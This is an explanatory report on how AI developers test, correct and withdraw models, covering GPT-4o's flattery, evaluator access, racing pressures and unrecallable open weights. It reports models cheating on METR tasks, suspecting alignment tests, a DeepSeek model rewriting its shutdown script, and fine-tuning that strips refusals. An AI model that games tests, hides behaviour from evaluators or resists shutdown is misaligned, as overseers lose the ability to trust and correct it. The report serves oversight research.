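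A developer can also hurt users by withdrawing a model they like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o protest against the removal of GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work and could not get the same results from its successor. Others had become attached to it as a companion and described its removal as a loss. Having no choice made people angrier and turned private complaints into a campaign.

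On January 29, 2026, OpenAI again announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on any given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. The protests resumed, but this time the company went ahead with the withdrawal.

By then several families and users had sued OpenAI over suicides and mental breakdowns that they blamed on GPT-4o. The people most attached to the model may have included some of those it was most likely to harm, so it is hard to say whether retiring it helped them overall. A gradual withdrawal with help for heavy users would probably have been kinder than a sudden one or none at all.

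OpenAI could undo the flattering GPT-4o update in a day partly because nobody had come to rely on it. GPT-4o itself, by contrast, had been available for more than a year when the company first tried to remove it.

### Cheap repairs and expensive interruptions

In all of these failures, the technical repair was probably cheap compared with developing a model. Engineers restored an old version, deleted some instructions, limited a feature or trained another filter. The suspension of Fable 5 was expensive because Anthropic could not sell the model while it negotiated with the government. If Anthropic had been allowed to keep selling the model during the repair, it would mainly have had to pay for staff time and handle some extra complaints about blocked requests.

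| Failure | Time until the main correction | What the developer did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | About 5 days | Restored the earlier version | Support for delusions and bad decisions; extent unknown |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 16 hours | Removed old instructions | Abusive public posts |
| Grok's altered photographs, from December 2025 | About 3 weeks, and incomplete | Limited the image tool in steps | An estimated 3 million sexualised images |
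| Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | 3 days to suspension; 19 more to return | Switched the model off, then added a classifier | None reported |

The developers' losses bore little relation to the harm. The only correction that measurably affected revenue followed a bypass that had caused no harm Anthropic knew of. xAI first responded to the altered photographs, which hurt a very large number of people, with a restriction that still let paying customers use the tool. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and xAI may yet pay large fines. But a developer that looked only at these cases would learn to worry somewhat more about alarming the government than about harming strangers.

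These cases also give limited support to the theory that easy repair leads to earlier release. OpenAI launched despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic openly planned to refine its filters after launch, as *Sell First, Fix Later* would predict. But neither company said it had tested less because it could correct the model later. OpenAI's account suggests it misread the evidence, which could also have happened to a company that could not roll a model back.

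OpenAI and Anthropic both promised more or better testing afterwards, but such promises are weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure. xAI's experience between May and July 2025 is a reason to doubt them. A developer would be more convincing if it published how often its new tests had delayed or stopped a launch.

### The failures that nobody sees

These cases became public because they were easy to notice. Grok's posts appeared on a social network, GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to anyone who asked it for an opinion, and Amazon's researchers were looking for gaps in Fable 5's safeguards. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients might run for months without anyone comparing enough answers to notice the difference.

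The public record probably makes correction look faster than it is. Suppose a developer releases models with ten faults over several years. It corrects the four obvious ones in 4 days each. The other six are subtle and go unnoticed for 200 days each, until the company happens to replace the model. The average for the known faults is 4 days, but the average for all ten is about 122.

The record also leaves out faults that companies caught in testing and fixed before launch, since these usually produce no incident to report. It therefore cannot show what share of faults testing catches. This bias could make careful companies look worse, because a developer that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will have more known failures than one that does neither. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update is much better documented than xAI's failure, in large part because OpenAI published two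 unusually frank accounts of it.

Researchers could estimate the true rates if developers gave them logs of every rollback and emergency change, including those no user noticed, and records of the faults testers found before launch. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for much the same reason.

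## Records of how long AI developers test before release

If developers lose too much by delaying a release, that pressure should shorten their testing, but they rarely publish how long they test. The record consists of press reports, remarks by outside testers, and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks.

### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days for safety tests, down from months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

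OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, published after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, reported that the company also denied compromising on safety. The partner, METR, is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would probably have raised its scores. A hurried test can reveal a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

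The shorter testing times are fairly well supported. Eight unnamed people described them, a named organisation had a similar experience, and OpenAI explained the reduction instead of disputing it. It is less clear whether the tests became worse, because automation can do in hours what once took weeks.

The reported length of testing also depends on which version of the model is counted. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as final launch candidates. A group that tested an early version for six weeks and the final one for four days could truthfully report either figure. It would learn most of what the model can do from the early version, but it could find faults introduced by late training only in the last four days.

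### Testing times for releases since 2025

The next table covers releases for which some figure exists.

| Release | Time on record | Amount of testing on record |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "Relatively short" for METR; days for some testers of new models at about that time | Five outside organisations tested o3 |
| gpt-oss (open-weight), August 2025 | Several weeks for an outside review of one test method | No total published |
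| Fable 5, June 2026 | The weeks before launch; no exact figure | Thousands of hours of attempts to break its safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 13 days between the limited preview and general release | At least 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A few days planned between limited and wider release | More than 54,000 simulated coding tasks |

Each row measures something different, so the table cannot show whether testing has become shorter since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) calls the period before that launch the company's "most extensive evaluation period yet" but doesn't say how long it lasted.

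The number of days a developer spends testing may be a poor measure of how much testing it does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used 700,000 hours of computing, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, to search for universal jailbreaks. A thousand such chips would take about 29 days to do that work and 10,000 would take just under three, so two developers could run the same tests and report times that differ by a factor of ten.

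Developers also reuse tests from earlier models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked whether jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing still worked and then ran new automated attacks. Repeating old attacks is quick and catches old faults that have returned. It is much less effective at revealing dangers that come with new abilities, which probably need the most testing time.

Astra debuted on September 3, 2026, 56 days after GPT-5.6's general release. To test Astra for six months, as it did GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to start in early March, four months before GPT-5.6 was generally available. Long tests are harder to fit in when developers replace their models this often, and each month of delay shortens the time a model is the best on the market.

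### What outside testers may see and publish

How much testers learn in a week also depends on their access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without permission once it is public. Before release, they need the developer's consent, so the developer can limit their time and access.

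A developer may also control what outside testers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms requiring them to get written approval before publishing. The company offers to pay all of them, whatever they find, though some refuse. METR takes no payment from developers but uses free access to their models.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, with access to the final version, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. A tester that hopes to be invited back may also soften its criticism without being asked.

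Even generous access for outside testers can come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Apollo cites a recent incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, that arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

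Access has improved since then. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers provided their most capable internal models. METR plans to repeat that exercise at intervals instead of waiting for each launch. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

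The team's first results appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could tell readers about the removal, but readers still have to trust its judgement on evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

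On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) covers all four.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Time and staff | Subject | Main limit on what the public learns |
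|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to escape control, and whether anyone would notice | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR | No length published | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | Work covers only the chosen run at first |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results about models used only inside the company |
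| Goodfire | No length published | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These terms are better for the public than those of the 2025 contracts. For example, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But most of this work does not test a particular model before launch, so it would not lengthen any testing period in the table of releases.

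### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety policies explicitly take competition into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Under version 2, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI first applied this version to o3 and o4-mini, and METR still judged GPT-5.6 against it in June 2026.

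A similar clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 replacement separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, so some of the strictest measures depend on other developers from the start.

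There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. In the original example, a month of tests cost 20 million dollars and prevented 60 million dollars in expected harm. If that harm comes from criminals who can already get 90% of the same help from a rival's model, the tests prevent only 6 million dollars in additional harm. Skipping them is then right for society as well as for the firm.

Under such a clause, one careless release can lower the standard for everybody, and each developer judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. The argument also applies only to misuse that criminals could easily move from one model to another. It does not cover flattery, for example, because a rival's flattering chatbot does not reduce the harm that ChatGPT's flattery does to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which should leave a public record if the company ever relies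 on the clause.

### Experiments on racing

There is little laboratory evidence about AI races. In the liability experiment described earlier, participants were asked to pay for safety but were not racing one another. The closest substitute is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as AI companies and governments. Its facilitators, drawing on 43 sessions, described races as destabilising, but they set up the scenario themselves and had no comparison group that played without a race.

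A controlled experiment would be easy to design. Players could develop an invented product, pay to make it safer, and earn a bonus for finishing first. Researchers could vary the bonus between groups and hold everything else constant. If players spent less on safety when second place earned nothing, that would be good evidence that the stakes of a race change behaviour. It would not show how much testing a company gives up when billions of dollars, a regulator and its own engineers' objections are involved.

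### Evidence against a simple race to the bottom

Competition does not always push developers to release their best models as soon as they can. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. It did not offer the model to the public, although no law required it to hold the model back.

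OpenAI and Google have since restricted access to their strongest hacking tools in similar ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, says the three companies reached this policy independently. Imitation and government pressure probably also played a part. If so, when one company restricted access, the others risked losing fewer customers by doing the same, because customers who wanted an unrestricted model had fewer alternatives.

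The restrictions can be brief. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone about two months after Glasswing began. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme, but promised paying ChatGPT customers all except its most powerful hacking functions "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company that is ahead also risks less by waiting, so Glasswing is better evidence about leaders than about developers trying to catch up.

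Competition has also affected promises about outside scrutiny. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access of an employee, Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four agreements but argues that they fall short of this promise, and Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI still gives outsiders more access than it did before Anthropic's pledge. Political pressure may explain part of the increase, since companies had also promised to work with independent evaluators in an agreement with the White House.

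In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would be a long delay at the current pace, since only 56 days separated GPT-5.6 and Astra. A company that expected to gain from racing would have little reason to propose such a rule, unless it thought the rule would hurt its rivals more. The proposal is consistent with the model of Kim and colleagues, in which competing firms can gain from a rule that requires them all to test.

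Later that month, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These insider accounts don't show how common the view was, but they are consistent with the decisions to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and to pause Anthropic's advanced releases. Neither decision is what one would expect from a simple race to the bottom.

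According to the same report, both companies had built these models and found them hard to control in internal tests. If a model speeds up a developer's own research, the developer can benefit without ever selling it. Competition may therefore be moving from the date of release to the work before it, where a longer test before launch would not help.

### Why an extra week may teach less

Another week of testing is most useful when the remaining uncertainty comes from having too few results. The UK AI Security Institute ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a simulated attack on a company network ten times, and the model succeeded seven times, compared with two in ten for GPT-5.5. On a set of expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0 percent, give or take 9.8 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0 percent, give or take 11.6. These ranges overlap, but four times as many tasks would roughly halve the margins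 and could settle which model was better.

More results are much less useful once a test has become too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7 percent of OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, even though OpenAI had already replaced most of an older set because it was too easy. Running the challenges for another week would only confirm that the model can solve nearly all of them. OpenAI would learn more from harder challenges, but experts need time to write them before testing can start.

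METR measures a model by how long a person would need to complete the software tasks the model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method.

| Treatment of cheating | Task length at which the model succeeds half the time | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
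| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Repeating the same tasks would not have fixed this, because the model would presumably have kept cheating.

The most serious obstacle is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This makes good behaviour in those tests less convincing, although it does not prove that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

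Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one of every 50 realistic tasks, but never when the model suspects a test. If the model suspected none of 1,000 tests, testers would expect to see the fault 20 times. If it suspected 96 percent of them, only 40 could reveal the fault, and the chance of missing it altogether would be about 45 percent. Another 1,000 tests would reduce that chance to about 20 percent. Testers would need 25 times as many tests to learn as much as they would if the model suspected none. If the model recognised every test of a certain kind, running more tests of that kind would not reveal the fault.

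Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* warns that this result is not as good as it sounds. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may only say so less often, and these rates don't show which.

More realistic tests and observation of the model in actual use would help. METR concluded that a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A week of work inside the company with that access could reveal more about this kind of fault than a month of testing the finished model.

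### The tests that nobody ran

System cards describe the tests that developers ran, but they seldom mention tests that a manager cut to meet a launch date. OpenAI had not tested a GPT-4o update for flattery, for instance, and the public learned this only because the update failed. Outsiders who saw only the number of weeks spent on testing would also misjudge how good it was, because a developer could cut its weakest tests and lose almost nothing, or keep a long programme of easy tests and drop the most important one.

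Drug companies face a similar temptation to leave out inconvenient trials, and many countries make them register a trial before it begins. An AI developer could give a regulator or an outside evaluator a dated list of planned tests before starting, and say at launch which ones it had dropped. The list could stay confidential if publishing it would help attackers.

Developers could also measure what more testing would have found. OpenAI planned to keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 throughout its deployment. Suppose these attacks uncovered three serious jailbreaks in the four weeks after launch, using only tools the company had before launch. Four more weeks of the same testing would probably have caught them before release. If developers published such counts for every model, along with the harm each fault had done by the time it was found, researchers could estimate the value of another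 month of testing.

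## Evidence on model weights that cannot be called back

A fault found after launch does less damage if the repair reaches everyone who has the product. In most industries, repairs don't reach everyone, even when they are free and the danger is serious. Developers can avoid this problem with hosted models, but not with models whose weights they have published.

### Recalls that miss many owners

American carmakers must repair safety defects for free and write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Even so, NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) shows that the major carmakers had fixed only 62.1 percent of the light vehicles they recalled between 2018 and 2022. This figure is from the fifth quarterly report after each repair became available, so it excludes later repairs.

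The repair rate was 84.1 percent when the oldest vehicle in the recall was no more than three years old, but 34.2 percent when it was at least ten. Newer cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, while older ones have often changed hands. Delay also seems to reduce repairs. Carmakers fixed about 67 percent of vehicles when owners heard within 60 days that a repair was available, and about 45 percent when that took more than a year. Other differences between the recalls may explain part of this gap, and NHTSA cannot verify the carmakers' figures.

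Installing a software patch takes less effort than taking a car to the garage, but many people still put it off. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) gives an example. Microsoft released a patch for a critical Windows flaw on March 14, 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, struck more than 200,000 computers that still lacked the patch. A month after that, despite the publicity, the NotPetya attack spread through the same flaw and cost the shipping company Maersk between $200 million and $300 million.

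Companies delay patches partly because they have to test each one first, which can cost around a thousand dollars per server. They also ignore the danger that their unpatched machines pose to everyone else. In August and colleagues' economic model, when an attack spreads from one unpatched machine to another,

chance that an unpatched user is hit = chance that an attack appears × share of users without the patch.

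If an attack is 50 percent likely and 40 percent of users lack the patch, each unpatched user has a 20 percent chance of being hit. If only 10 percent lack it, that chance falls to 5 percent. August and colleagues suggest that vendors charge extra for the right to refuse updates and give a discount to customers who accept automatic ones, but a developer that gives its weights away can't offer a discount because it charges nothing.

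### Why published weights are harder to correct

A carmaker can find most of its customers through registration records, but a developer that publishes model weights usually doesn't know who has them, because anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. Many developers also use permissive licences, which let people keep, alter and share the model without requiring them to install a newer version.

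The developer also has no way to switch the copies off. Forkast reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, take up 1.4 terabytes and can run on machines with no outside connection. An ordinary hard drive can store them. But running a model that large takes expensive servers, so a government could still pressure the companies that host it for others. That would probably stop casual users but not a well-funded group.

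Altered versions add to the problem. Users retrain a model for their own purposes, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or merge it with other models. A fault in the original can remain after these changes, and someone using a retrained version under a different name may not realise that a correction applies to it.

Model corrections also differ from car recalls in that some users benefit from the fault. A criminal who uses a model because its safeguards fail has a strong reason to keep the old version. Suppose a million people use an open-weight model and 1,000 of them use it for fraud. If 90 percent of users install a corrected version, that is a larger share than most car recalls reach. Yet fraud might not fall at all, because all 1,000 fraudsters could be among the 100,000 users who kept the old version. Corrected weights are much more useful against faults that users dislike, such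 as wrong medical answers.

### Three attempts to take a model back

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed it about a day later. The team said it had accidentally missed a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. The test checks how readily a model produces abusive text. The team promised to publish the models again after running it.

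By then other people had downloaded the weights. The licence allowed them to share copies, and they soon put some back on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Others made compressed and retrained versions, and commercial hosting companies offered access to the largest model. Microsoft does not appear to have republished its own version.

Removing WizardLM-2 achieved very little. If the models had been hosted, users would have lost access only briefly while Microsoft's team ran the missing test. But nobody has traced serious harm to the missing test. The models were retrained versions of open-weight models from the French company Mistral, so anyone who wanted a model without Microsoft's safety checks could already get one.

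Meta could not recall the weights of its LLaMA model after they leaked in 2023. In February it offered them only to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running a compressed version on laptops. Critics feared a surge in automated spam and fraud, though nobody has shown that LLaMA caused one. Meta released the next version openly that July.

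The leak confirms that a developer cannot rely on a small trial group to keep weights private.

Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train the model. They recommended that websites stop distributing versions of the model without safeguards. Runway removed its official copy in August 2024 and gave no public explanation. By then many altered versions existed, and other users kept the original available on Hugging Face.

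This case involved much more serious harm than the other two. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse imagery, had already reported that offenders were using open image generators to make new material. A takedown may still have deterred some people from downloading the model, but nobody has measured how many.

### Whether permanence leads to more testing

In theory, a developer should test more before publishing weights than before launching a hosted model, because waiting has option value. OpenAI did something like this in July 2025, when it postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, to run more safety tests. Sam Altman said the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them on August 5, less than four weeks later.

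Developers often test how reliably an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker can retrain the model before making such requests. As part of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore made a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

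The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared both versions with OpenAI's hosted model o3, and also compared the biology version with other open-weight models.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
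|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, sometimes by very little |
| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

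The experiment has some limits. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But they used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product. The reassuring results on hacking apply only to models of that generation. In 2025 the altered model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints, but a year later Kimi K3 completed a harder one.

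Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI say they put more emphasis than in earlier releases on the harm gpt-oss would add to existing risks, because OpenAI could do little after publishing the model. OpenAI also had a large hosted business and a reputation to protect, so its caution may not be typical of open-weight developers.

#### What Chinese developers have published

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and they have published few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of those models, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have run private tests, and the count includes years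 when few developers anywhere published such results. Without a similar count for American companies, it is hard to tell how unusual the figure is.

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16, 2026. Z.ai, the developer, published no results for hacking ability, safeguards, or attacks that hijack an AI agent.

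GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI's assessment is dated July 8, three weeks after the weights became publicly available to download. This was too late to delay the release, though the assessment could still serve as a warning to users.

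Moonshot AI left more time for outside testing. It launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI released a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

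Moonshot then published the weights. That may have been reasonable, since K3 was well behind the leading hosted models, but eleven days is a short trial before a release that cannot be undone. The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

Moonshot also had a commercial reason not to wait. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days because it ran out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could host K3 on their own machines. Publishing the weights can be the quickest way for a developer short of chips to win users, which gives the developer a reason to test for less time.

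#### DeepSeek's new rules

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted rules that treat publishing a model's weights as riskier than hosting the model. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will assess downloadable models separately from its hosted services and test them without the safeguards that run on its servers. It will rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

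According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the outside evaluator Concordia AI recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of cases with the company's filters on and 40 percent with them off. Testing only the hosted service would have missed most of this behaviour, which helps explain the separate tests.

| Model's ability in an area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
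|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading hosted models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At or above leading hosted models | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the company's "red lines" |

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee's members will come from DeepSeek's own management, product, operations, safety and legal staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models.

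The rules also depend on what other developers do. A DeepSeek model that needed committee approval may need only the standard assessment once a less careful company publishes a stronger model. The American policies that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does have the same weakness. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether they will ever stop a release.

So far there is good evidence that OpenAI delayed one release because the weights could not be recalled afterward, and some evidence that DeepSeek has changed its procedures for the same reason. The rest of the record doesn't suggest that developers generally test more because they can't recall the weights.

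### Whether safeguards survive retraining

Testing before release matters more because ordinary refusal training does not survive everything users can do to a model. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such training as often easy to reverse. AISI didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more attempts. CAISI warns that its tests of GLM-5.2 give only a lower bound on possible misuse, because it left the model's built-in safeguards in place during testing.

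Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined some of these methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A developer that tests such a safeguard against only a few attacks may therefore greatly overestimate its strength.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data seems to work better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

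OpenAI tried a milder version of this approach, with less effect. It roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Removing dangerous material entirely may still work. Filtering seems less likely to prevent misuse for hacking, because hacking relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

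### The case for publishing weights

One benefit of published weights is outside scrutiny. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not limit CAISI's access or edit its conclusions. DeepSeek makes a similar argument for openness and adds that local copies help people who defend computer networks.

Users can also benefit when weights cannot be recalled, because they gain control over the model they use. AISI notes that they can build on a version the developer cannot change or withdraw. People who depended on GPT-4o could have kept using it if they had held a copy. A company running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept working during the suspension of Fable 5.

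Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use, for attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices.

Supporters of openness also argue that one more release adds little risk when similar models already exist. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the most capable models on a broader set of tests.

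The release of model weights is permanent, but the harm it adds is limited if somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model. Suppose misuse of a newly published model would cost the public 20 million dollars a month, and somebody else will publish an equally capable one in five months anyway. Publishing now adds about 100 million dollars of harm. If honest users would gain 30 million dollars a month from having the model early, or 150 million in all, publishing is worthwhile.

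The argument is weaker if developers influence one another. If each expects the others to publish soon, they may all do so, and nobody finds out whether restraint would have lasted. Months of delay also give defenders more time to prepare.

Small increases in capability also add up. If each of ten releases is 5 percent more capable than the one before, the tenth is about 63 percent more capable than the model that preceded the series, though no single release looked like a big advance. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

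Earlier releases can also weaken the case for safeguards on hosted models. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by pointing out that weaker models could produce the same exploit. As open-weight models become more capable, developers of hosted models can truthfully make that argument more often.

### What hosted developers cannot undo

A developer can also lose control of a model it never meant to publish. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer leaked a compressed copy of one of the company's models in January 2024. Theft of a frontier model would be much more serious, because the thief would have its abilities without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. A developer that hosts its model and considers theft plausible therefore has a reason to test the model without those safeguards too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

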